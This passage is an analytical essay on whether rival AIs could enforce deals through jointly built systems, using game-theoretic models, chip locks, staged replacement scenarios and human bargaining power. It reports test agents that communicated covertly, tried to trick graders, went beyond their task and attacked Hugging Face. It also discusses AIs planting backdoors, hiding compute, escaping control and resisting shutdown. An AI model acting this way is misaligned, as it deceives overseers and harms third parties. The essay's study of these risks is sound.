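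B may think that A might be honest even when cheating would pay. After an inspection that finds nothing, B should sign only if the remaining chance of a flaw is at most 20 percent, because signing is then worth at least 0.8 × 50 = 40 to B, as much as fighting. If *t* is the chance that A is the kind of AI that cheats when it pays, the chance of a flaw after such an inspection is

*t*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *td*).

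Setting this to 20 percent gives the skill B needs. B never needs a skill above 83 percent, since at that level even a selfish A has no reason to cheat.

| Chance that A would cheat if it paid | Share of planted flaws B must be able to find |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | None |
| 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 60% or more | 83% |

If A can plant an undetectable backdoor, *d* is close to zero, and B should sign only if it already thinks A is at least 80 percent likely to be honest.

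It may be hard for B to know its own *d*. B could ask a third party to hide flaws in a similar system and then count how many it finds. But A's flaws might be subtler than any the third party could invent, so B should probably treat the result as an upper limit on *d*.

A better offer from A doesn't necessarily help. An honest A would never offer B more than 60 units, because it could expect 40 for itself by fighting now. But an A that plans to take everything loses nothing by promising B 70, so B should be more suspicious of an offer like that.

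A penalty for getting caught is more useful. If A forfeits *P* units a year whenever B finds a planted flaw, honesty is A's best choice as long as *P* ≥ 50/*d* − 60. If B finds half of all flaws, *P* must be at least 40. If B finds one in ten, it must be at least 440, more than four times what the data centres produce. No penalty deters A from planting a flaw that B can never find. B would also need to prove that the flaw was deliberate, or A would have to accept a penalty for honest mistakes too.

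B can also limit what the enforcer controls. If a corrupt enforcer could reduce B's share only to 20 instead of zero, B could accept a 33 percent chance of a flaw. If the enforcer could reduce B's share only to 40, even a corrupt one would leave B no worse off than fighting.

Or the two could swap roles, so that B builds the enforcer and A inspects it. A could not plant anything, and it could expect to find whatever B planted. B would have to reject any change suggested by A that B did not understand. The enforcer might be less capable, and A might still find an honest mistake of B's and keep quiet about it, as it could with a smart contract. But B would be relying on its ability to avoid mistakes rather than to outwit a stronger opponent.

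An honest A should be willing to accept arrangements like these, since it loses 10 units a year too if B refuses to sign.

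## Can such arrangements govern physical power?

Code can enforce a deal by itself only when the thing at stake is a record. A coin on a blockchain is an entry in a ledger, so changing the entry moves the coin. A smart contract could record that A's missiles now belong to B, but the missiles would still be in A's silos, and whoever had the launch codes could still fire them. Changing the recorded owner of a factory or data centre wouldn't transfer physical control of it either.

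In *Fully-automated liberalism?*, Reinsberg (2020) examined whether blockchains could help states cooperate and found the same limit. He imagined a climate agreement in which governments would put deposits into smart contracts and lose them automatically if they missed their targets. He concluded that any rule that needs enforcement outside the blockchain is as weak as ordinary international law against a powerful state that breaks its word. States that expect automatic punishment may also promise only what they would have done anyway, and the most powerful states have the most reason to stay out.

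To govern physical power, an enforcer has to know what is happening in the world and control what machines do there.

### When accurate records are enough

Ciliberto and colleagues worked out when a contract that holds in the Airlock's records also holds in the world. Suppose A has agreed to own at most 50 missiles. The records must remain a correct description of A's arsenal for as long as the deal lasts, which they call fidelity. The terms must also be strong enough that any world matching compliant records is safe, which they call adequacy. If ρ(*w*, *s*) means that the records *s* correctly describe the world *w*, and C(*s*) means that the records satisfy the contract, adequacy requires that

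ρ(*w*, *s*) and C(*s*) together imply Safe(*w*).

Proof checking keeps C true and fidelity keeps ρ true, so the world stays safe.

Fidelity depends partly on how the parties word the record. "A has 40 missiles" can become false overnight, while "Inspectors counted 40 missiles on 1 March" stays true but gives B little information about June. Ciliberto and colleagues allow for records that give a safe upper bound instead of an exact figure. If A's factories can build at most two missiles a month, then *m* months after the count A has at most 40 + 2*m*. B can therefore be sure for five months that A is within the limit of 50, and the inspectors have to return by the end of that period.

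If A has a secret factory, that upper limit is wrong, and checking proofs will not reveal the mistake. Adequacy can also fail, because A could stay below 50 missiles and build armed drones instead.

Inspectors have kept accurate records of large weapons. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for years and checked what left through its gate. But armies have long fooled observers. In 1944, the Allies used dummy landing craft to mislead Germany about where they would invade. An enforcer that relied on cameras and satellites could be deceived too, just as any smart contract that relies on an oracle can be given false data.

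Ciliberto and colleagues also require that the agent have no way around the Airlock, a condition they call isolation. Isolation is stricter than necessary, because A could keep direct control of a tractor factory if nothing it could do there would break the deal.

Isolating A does not protect a resource from B or anyone else. To do that, Ciliberto and colleagues rely on custody, which means every use of the resource has to go through the enforcer. The Airlock can take custody of a password by keeping it secret. Taking custody of a missile silo is much harder, because someone can cut through the fence. The enforcer would need locks that A can't break, guards that A can't defeat, or machines that no longer obey A.

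### Locks inside the equipment

The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks in the early 1960s, partly because it had stationed many of the weapons in allied countries. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Some versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes. Engineers put the lock deep inside the weapon, so a thief would have to rebuild part of the weapon to bypass it.

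A and B could each hold half of a code, so that neither could use a weapon alone. Britain and the United States had a similar arrangement for the Thor missiles stationed in England from 1958 to 1963. A British officer held the key that launched the missile, and an American officer held the key that armed its warhead.

Ukraine's experience suggests how much such controls can achieve. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, but Moscow kept the codes, so Ukraine could not use the weapons. Many analysts thought its engineers could have got around the controls eventually, since Ukraine had a large missile industry. Ukraine gave up the warheads instead, and the last ones left in 1996.

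A lock on equipment in A's possession only delays A. B is safe if breaking the lock takes A longer than B needs to notice the tampering and respond. If A needs a year to break the lock and inspectors visit every month, B has at least eleven months' warning. If a more capable A needs only two weeks, it could break the lock between visits.

A could also build a new weapon without a lock. Permissive action links were never meant to prevent this, because they keep everyone except the government that makes a weapon from using it. A and B would also have to control production, which is easier for things that only a few factories can make.

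AI chips are a good candidate for this kind of control. Researchers have proposed fitting them with locks known as hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor attached to the chip would check each job against agreed rules and block any job that broke them. It could also limit how many chips work together, or require a licence that expires unless both A and B renew it. If A cut the chips off from the outside world, they would stop when the licence ran out. A sealed case would erase the processor's keys if anyone opened it.

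By the end of 2025, only the simpler parts of this idea were close to use. Nvidia's newest data-centre chips supported remote attestation, and the company was developing optional software that would show operators where their chips were. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Locks that could enforce detailed rules about what a chip computes were still research designs.

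Chip locks also face political obstacles. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that they never should. A lock that only the United States could operate would give it power over China's data centres, so rivals would probably accept only a lock that neither could operate alone.

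Chip locks cannot disarm a country, because many weapons don't need AI chips. The computer that guides a 1960s nuclear missile is far weaker than the one in a phone. But the locks could slow A's growth, the cause of the conflict in the data-centre example. If they kept A's chance of winning at 60 percent instead of 80, A could expect only 48 units a year from fighting and would prefer the 50 it gets from the deal.

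### An enforcer with its own force

A lock can't punish whoever breaks it, so some proposals give the enforcer weapons. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. No country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and the plan failed.

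A later American proposal, made in 1961, also failed. It would have reduced national forces in three stages, until no state was strong enough to challenge a United Nations peace force.

How strong would such a force have to be? Suppose that the larger force always wins, and that A and B each hand over a share *x* of their forces to the enforcer. If A started with a fraction *a* of their combined forces, it keeps *a*(1 − *x*) and the enforcer has *x*. The enforcer can defeat A without B's help if *x* is greater than *a*/(1 + *a*). But A and B might also want to be able to stop the enforcer if it turned against them. Together they keep 1 − *x*, so they can do this only if *x* is less than one half. Both conditions hold when

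*a*/(1 + *a*) < *x* < 1/2.

If A and B are equally strong, each has to hand over between a third and a half of its forces. If A has 80 percent of the total, the range narrows to between 44 and 50 percent. With ten equal parties the range is much wider, because an enforcer with as little as 9.1 percent of everyone's forces could defeat any one of them. Adding parties makes joint construction less stable but makes an armed enforcer easier to control, as long as the parties would unite against it. The enforcer could try to prevent that by offering some of them a share of what it took from the rest.

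The balance also has to hold as the parties' forces grow. Suppose two parties, A and B, start with 50 units of force each and both give 40 percent to the enforcer. The enforcer then has 40 units and each party keeps 30. If A's forces later quadruple to 120, A is stronger than the enforcer and B combined, who have 70. The enforcer would therefore need a share of everything A builds later.

Rivals can also agree to enforce a treaty with their own forces. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on dangerous AI development. Members would pressure a country that refused to comply, with sanctions, for example, and disrupt its AI projects if necessary. That might work against a small country, but if the United States or China broke the rules, the other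 would have to do most of the enforcing, which could lead to the war they wanted to avoid.

### Staged replacement

The Baruch Plan failed partly because the two sides could not agree on who should give up what first. Staged replacement is meant to avoid this problem by having both sides hand over power in small, matching steps. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes it in a detailed scenario of a race between American and Chinese AI. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and extensive expert feedback, but it is a forecast of one possible future and offers no evidence that staged replacement would work.

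In the *AI 2027* scenario, the two countries' AIs design a successor that will either carry out a compromise between them or always obey a treaty. Both countries then replace their old systems with it. The scenario treats this design as impossible today but easy once people know how to control the goals of a superintelligent AI. A developer who could make such an AI follow a company's rules could make it follow a treaty instead.

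The replacement is harder, because each side has to check that the other is carrying it out. But breaking the deal partway through would be dangerous. If A broke it when both sides had replaced 30 percent of their infrastructure, the new systems in A's territory would turn against it. A would have to fight them and everything B had with its remaining 70 percent.

If each side starts with a force of 1 and has replaced a fraction *r* of it, the side that breaks the deal has 1 − *r* against 1 + *r*. At 30 percent, that is 0.7 against 1.3. Suppose also that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total force. The last column shows the case where A is four times as strong as B, which gives A the 80 percent chance of winning from the data-centre example.

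| Share replaced on each side | Defector's force against the rest, if A and B are equal | Chance that the defector wins | Chance that A wins if it is four times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 against 1.0 | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.9 against 1.1 | 45% | 72% |
| 30% | 0.7 against 1.3 | 35% | 56% |
| 50% | 0.5 against 1.5 | 25% | 40% |
| 90% | 0.1 against 1.9 | 5% | 8% |

A fight leaves 80 units a year for the winner, so A prefers an even split, which gives it 50, whenever its chance of winning is below 62.5 percent. If the parties are equally strong, A's chance is below that level from the start. If A is four times as strong, its chance falls below that level once both sides have replaced about 22 percent of their forces. Replacing 37.5 percent is enough however strong A is. These figures depend on the simple rule for who wins, but they suggest that staged replacement could start to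 hold A to the deal well before all the forces are replaced.

A and B could begin while they are equally strong. If A's strength relative to B quadruples at a steady rate over the year, A's chance of winning stays at or below 62.5 percent for about the first four and a half months. Both would need to replace about 6 percent of their forces by the middle of the year and 22 percent by the end. A's 22 percent applies to all the forces it has by then, including those built since the start. If A keeps all its new machines under its own control, the share it has replaced will fall.

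Once A and B have replaced more than half of their forces, they can no longer defeat the new system even if they unite against it, so they should finish all their checking before then. If a backdoor makes the new system secretly favour A, the numbers are reversed, and at 30 percent replacement A would have 1.3 against B's 0.7.

### Where a replacement could break down

Staged replacement offers little protection at the start. With 1 percent replaced, a defector has 0.99 units of force against 1.01, so something else, such as the losses from fighting, has to keep the peace. *AI 2027* suggests replacing the most important chips first. If a tenth of the chips controlled half of each side's forces, replacing that tenth would have the same effect as replacing half of all the chips.

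A surprise attack would make the early stages even more dangerous. If A could destroy a fraction *f* of the forces against it before they responded, A would have 1 − *r* against (1 + *r*)(1 − *f*). The two sides would be evenly matched if *f* were 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which is 18 percent when both sides have replaced 10 percent of their forces, and 67 percent when they have replaced half.

Suppose A and B are equally strong, and a surprise attack would destroy half of the other side's forces. Before any replacement, A would have a 67 percent chance of winning if it attacked first. That chance is worth about 53 units a year, so A would rather attack than accept 50. The same is true of B. Once each side had replaced 9 percent of its forces, neither would gain by attacking. But announcing the plan might itself cause an attack, because each side would know that it was about to lose its best chance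 to win.

A would also know exactly where the new systems on its territory are, and it might control their power supply. If it shut them all down at once, it would face a force of 1 instead of 1 + *r*. At 30 percent, it would have 0.7 against 1, which is still worse than the even fight it could have had at the start.

A side that replaces its forces faster than the other neither gains nor loses protection if the new systems fight as well as the old ones. Suppose A and B start with equal forces, counted as 1 each, and B has replaced 30 percent of its forces while A has replaced none. If A breaks the deal, B's old and new systems both fight against it, so the forces are still 1 against 1. If the new systems are only half as effective, B has 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 against A's 1. If they are still being installed and can't fight at all, B has only 0.7. Replacing 5 percent at a time, with a check after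 each step, would keep B from ever being more than 0.05 behind.

Adding up forces makes little sense for nuclear weapons. If A has replaced 95 percent of its forces but still has 50 warheads, it can destroy most of B's large cities. A may be unable to win a war, but it can use that threat to demand better terms. The two sides would have to deal with nuclear weapons separately, perhaps by putting jointly controlled locks on them before replacing anything else.

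### Hidden data centres

A could replace everything B can see and keep a secret data centre running its old AI. *AI 2027* acknowledges that both sides could easily do this, but argues that it would become increasingly risky. Once most of A's infrastructure was running the new system, that system would be bound to search A's own territory for violations.

If A has hidden forces *h*, it can break the deal with 1 − *r* + *h* against 1 + *r*. The two sides are equal when *h* = 2*r*. At 5 percent replacement, A needs hidden forces equal to only a tenth of its original declared forces. At 30 percent it needs 60 percent, and when replacement is complete it needs as much as A and B once had together, which would be hard to hide. However, a small hidden data centre might be enough to find a flaw in the new system or design a biological weapon, and then the size of A's forces would matter much less.

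Scher and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies could find hidden AI chips by tracing sales and shipments, monitoring electricity use, interviewing whistleblowers and demanding inspections at short notice. New chips are easier to follow because only a few companies make them. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would work if countries adopted it now, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

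The size of a banned project greatly affects how easily it can be detected. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which a hundred of Nvidia's B200 chips, running at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, could reach in about 51 days. A hundred chips use about as much electricity as a large office building, so they would be fairly easy to hide. Agent-1, an early model in *AI 2027*, takes 4,000 times as much computation to train. Training it in 51 days would require 400,000 chips, and the chips alone would use around 400 megawatts. B could probably detect a project of that size, but it could easily miss the smaller one. As training methods improve, a hundred chips will also produce a more capable AI.

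The longer the search continues, the more likely it is to find a hidden site, at least if the sites don't help A to avoid it. If investigators have a 5 percent chance of finding a given site each month, the site has a 16 percent chance of staying secret for three years. Using ten small sites instead of one would limit what A lost with each discovery, but any discovery would expose the cheating. If each site had the same 5 percent monthly chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance of all ten staying secret for a year would be about 0.2 percent.

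### Consensus-1 in two scenarios

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the race continues, and the American AI Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart persuade their governments to build up their armed forces. Military leaders allow AI to act without human approval, and by the end of 2028 the two countries' new factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, the AIs propose to end the arms race by replacing themselves with a successor, Consensus-1. They design both the new AI and the hardware it runs on. Under international monitoring, both countries replace all the chips that were running the old AIs.

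Replacing the chips transfers so much physical power because the AIs already run the factories, robots and drones. If human crews still operated the weapons, they would keep control of them after the chips were replaced. Staged replacement could therefore govern physical power only after both countries had handed most of that power to AI, which is itself risky.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, describes a more difficult transition. In this scenario, two AIs with their own goals have gained influence over many governments and armed forces. They threaten war, then reach a deal with a third AI that serves the United States. The three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce a public treaty on AI and a secret agreement to divide the resources of space.

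| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* |
|---|---|---|
| Where Consensus-1 runs | On all the chips that ran the old AIs, or their replacements | On most of the world's AI chips |
| What makes the replacement hard to undo | Each side would have to fight its own new systems | The new chips can run only Consensus-1 |
| What keeps the peace meanwhile | Each side monitors the other's replacement | A near-total shutdown of AI data centres, with inspections |
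| Physical power it gains | Factories, robots and drones that AI already ran | Control of most AI computing, used to enforce the treaty |

Manufacturing enough of the new chips takes almost a year. Until then, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train AI on those chips. Inspectors from several countries watch the data centres that stay open. Later, tamper-resistant devices let auditors check that servers are not training AI, so the cables can go back in. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips and enforces a speed limit on AI development.

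The shutdown solves the problem of small *r*, because neither side has to rely on a barely started replacement. But it makes hidden data centres more valuable. Intelligence agencies in the scenario hope that less than 5 percent of all AI computing power is hidden. With only about 10 percent still running openly, a hidden 5 percent would be half as large as what the inspectors were watching, and might be the only part still training new models.

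Hidden computing power could remain a threat after the declared data centres reopen. A hidden 5 percent would have to grow 19-fold to match the other 95 percent. If the speed limit kept the declared part from growing, and the hidden part doubled every year without anyone finding it, catching up would take a little over four years.

Consensus-1 in the new scenario comes from *AI 2027*, so its appearance in both is not independent support. The new scenario's author tried other endings first and ran into problems with them. He also thinks it plausible that the treaty would collapse and lead to world war, and he chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out.

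Even if Consensus-1 ran on every AI chip, it would not automatically control weapons that don't depend on those chips. In the 2026 scenario, the hostile AIs never manage to break into any country's nuclear command systems, and Consensus-1 does not take those systems over. Terrorist groups have also begun making biological weapons with help from one of the AIs. A laboratory can make these weapons without AI chips, so the United States has to search for them with mass surveillance.

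## Where would such deals leave humans?

Two AIs that can make a binding deal might agree to divide everything between themselves, including what humans own. Whether they would do so depends on how much they still need humans, how well humans could resist, and whether robbing humans would make the AIs trust each other less.

### The exclusion argument

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans should expect to be left out of such deals. They are answering the hope that AIs will need property rights among themselves and will therefore respect everyone's. They doubt that several AIs of similar ability will exist, since one might get far enough ahead to control everything. But if several do exist, they argue, two of them could promise not to touch each other's property without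 also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans.

Two AIs might trust each other to keep a deal because they could inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that the other could see they were trustworthy. They could also oversee the building of a third AI to represent them both. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could not take part in such a deal, because they would lack the skill to propose a trustworthy design and could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

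The argument combines four claims, which depend to different degrees on whether AIs can verify an enforcer.

| Claim | Does it depend on AIs being able to verify an enforcer? |
|---|---|
| Humans are too weak to make AIs pay for taking their property | No |
| AIs can make deals with each other hold | Yes, unless they can read each other's minds or already want the same things |
| Humans cannot safely join such a deal | No, it depends on what humans can verify |
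| Robbing humans would not cost an AI the trust of other AIs | Partly, because an AI that can verify a deal has less need to judge its partner by how it treats humans |

Humans' bargaining power would depend more on how weak they are than on whether they understand the enforcer. Suppose two AIs, A and B, unite against humans in a fight over 100 units of output a year. The AIs have a 90 percent chance of winning, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the output. They can expect 72 units from fighting, so they would do better to accept any lasting peace that leaves humans with less than 28. Humans can expect 8 from fighting, so a peace deal could leave them with anything from 8 to 28, even if they don't understand the AIs' code. If A and B were certain to win and the fight destroyed nothing, humans would have no bargaining power, however well they understood the enforcer.

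If A and B were growing stronger, humans would still need an enforcer, because they would be in B's position in the data-centre example. They would have to inspect a system built by something much more capable than they are, and a weaker party that can't find planted flaws should usually refuse to sign. They could have their own AI inspect it, much as one of the three AIs that design Consensus-1 serves the United States. But that AI would have to be about as capable as A and B, and humans would need to know it was on their side.

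### Would robbing humans make AIs distrust each other?

The blogger guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. He points out that Alaska's wealth, not counting federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and the economy would collapse. Similarly, an AI that helped to rob humans would have to wonder whether its own property would be taken next.

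Yudkowsky and Soares reject this argument. Nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens, and they expect AIs to distinguish just as easily between robbing humans and robbing other AIs.

Whether AIs would gain from robbing humans can depend on the enforcer. Suppose humans own 20 of the 100 units, AIs A and B own 40 each, and human institutions keep A and B from fighting each other. A and B could together take the humans' 20 units, each losing 4 units a year by doing so. If they then divided everything equally and peacefully, each would have 46. But taking the units would also destroy the institutions that kept the peace. If A and B then fought, and the fight destroyed a fifth of the output, each would have an average of 36. They would therefore gain from robbing humans only if the chance of a fight afterwards was below 60 percent.

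An enforcer that both AIs trusted could bring the chance of war between them close to zero, which could make attacking humans worthwhile for them. Humans may therefore be safer while AIs are bad at making deals with each other.

Jointly built enforcers, which guive calls "treaty bots", will in his view be of limited use because they could contain hidden backdoors and some AIs would be better than others at inspecting them. He also expects there to be many AIs with different levels of skill. The less skilled ones would have reason to oppose a rule that protected only AIs able to verify an enforcer, since it might not protect them.

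His argument doesn't depend on human labour being worth anything, but it assumes that no single AI can win alone. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI will improve its own software in an explosive burst, which might produce an AI that can. This is a personal estimate, and he admits the data behind it are very noisy. If AIs instead join the economy gradually, he expects them to depend on the existing system of property rights and to have a stake in keeping it.

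### Infrastructure that humans run

AIs that wanted to enforce a deal today would have to rely on people, who run the courts, the banks that hold deposits and the companies that certify secure chips. People also maintain the blockchains, and the DAO case showed that they can change a ledger when they dislike what a contract has done. Humans could refuse to enforce a deal directed against them, or at least notice it.

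Humans might find it hard to notice such deals. A and B could publish only a hash of their agreement on a blockchain, which would not reveal the terms. A deposit for a hostile deal could look like one for an ordinary sale.

Refusing would also require humans to act together. If ten countries could each host the enforcer, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refused would be only 35 percent. A country that expected to gain from the deal might offer to host it.

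This leverage lasts only until AIs can build and run replacements, or control the people who operate the originals. Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans could also prepare to destroy things that AIs value more than humans do. Their example is an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips. This might do great harm to AIs but less to humans, because most everyday computing runs on other hardware.

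In the earlier example, suppose humans could ensure that any fight destroyed half of the output instead of a fifth. A and B could then expect only 45 units from attacking, so they would do better to accept a lasting peace that left humans with up to 55. The threat would not need to be perfectly reliable, and Salib and Goldstein make the same point about a switch that could shut down dangerous AIs. But the threat would be useless against an AI that could disable the system first or make its own chips.

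### Letting AIs sign contracts with humans

Humans could also offer AIs deals of their own. Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning it has goals humans don't want it to have, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to resist. In their model, each side does best by trying to disable the other first, although both would prefer peace.

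A contract that simply promised peace would not help, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. A legal right not to be shut down would not help much either. An AI could not trust humans to keep honouring it, which is the same commitment problem with the roles reversed.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then, for example, sell humans a cancer cure in return for computing time. A court can enforce a deal of that size. No court would have to enforce peace between humans and AIs, because both sides would lose the profits from all their future trades if they fought. Mutual attack would remain an equilibrium, however, because a side that expected the other to attack would still do best to attack first.

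Humans would need something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein explain why they might still have it even if AIs were better at every job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost earnings. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes twice as long. An AI short of chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers and save its computing time for more valuable work.

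How humans fare depends on what the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy might prefer to take the whole supply and let humans starve.

Salib and Goldstein think contracts would help mainly with AIs of moderate power, which might win a fight with humans but would lose a lot in it. Contracts make little difference with weak AIs, which humans can control anyway. If the first candidates for these rights are so powerful that they have little to fear from humans and little to gain from trade, they write, "We are dead either way." Yudkowsky and Soares also think legal ownership would not protect humans from AIs like that. They compare it to a city where the law gives mice most of the property and lets them make all the big decisions, and predict that the human residents would soon hold nearly all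 the power.

The disagreement is partly about how long AIs will remain only moderately powerful. Contracts could shorten that period if AIs spent their earnings on weapons or on improving themselves. Salib and Goldstein would therefore ban AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, require them to disclose how they use their computing power, and deny them broad rights to privacy or to copy themselves. They would base fines on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, since it might not have harmed anyone yet. But humans would have to detect the violations, which would be harder with more capable AIs.

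A court also needs to know which AI signed a contract. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The AIs running it would have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might spend the corporation's money on something else. Over time, each corporation should come to act like a single party with stable goals, and a court could fine it.

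If A and B each ran a corporation of this kind, they could sign an ordinary contract and let a human court enforce it. Humans would be part of the arrangement from the beginning. But if A were strong enough, it could still ignore a ruling, and it would have to trust the humans who owned its corporation not to empty the accounts.

AIs have other reasons to doubt human promises. The people who make a promise may leave their jobs, and their successors may not feel bound by it. Humans could put the payment into a smart contract that the AI can read, but an AI running on the humans' computers would still have to check that the blockchain it sees is real.

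### Would misaligned AIs need an enforcer?

An enforcer is useful only to AIs that might betray each other. Yudkowsky and Soares treat copies that all work towards the same end as parts of a single AI, and such copies would have nothing to divide. AIs with different goals might also work together for a while without an enforcer, for example if each needed the others' help to escape human control. They would need one afterwards to divide what they had gained, and if they expected to fight over it, they might never start working together.

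AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without an enforcer, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

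Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They wanted to trick the software they thought would grade their work, and most joined the attack because they hoped to learn how it worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but very few held back.

METR found only a few explicit trades between the agents and did not notice any agents free-riding on others' work. Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing so that the others could learn from the results.

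They also invented rules for working together, such as sending "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to tell them to stop. Following these rules was voluntary. In one case, an agent waited for a missing colleague, announced a countdown and acted only when nobody objected. In another, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures. The signatures could expose impersonators but could not force an agent to keep a promise.

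This is weak evidence about A and B, because the agents were not rivals. About 95 percent were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They had the same kind of task, and one agent's success did not reduce another's score, so unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, they had little to gain by betraying each other. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their behaviour. Two AIs from competing developers that wanted the same data centres would have much more reason to lie and break promises.

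The investigators warn that GPT-5.6 Sol may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on the model to read the transcripts.

The incident is more relevant to the proposal for AI contracts. Salib and Goldstein warn that contracts might stop giving AIs a reason to keep the peace if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. A thousand copies that shared a goal could pool their earnings and act as one powerful party, even if each copy was weak. The July agents formed large teams within days without being asked.

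The evidence is also mixed on how much control humans have when they run the servers. On 6 July, OpenAI erased an earlier message board by replacing the system the agents had used to communicate. Two days later, agents in a new round of tests were sending messages through the replacement. Hugging Face cut off the remaining attackers on 13 July, but by then they had copied private data. Most of the agents had stopped running the day before, for reasons METR could not establish.
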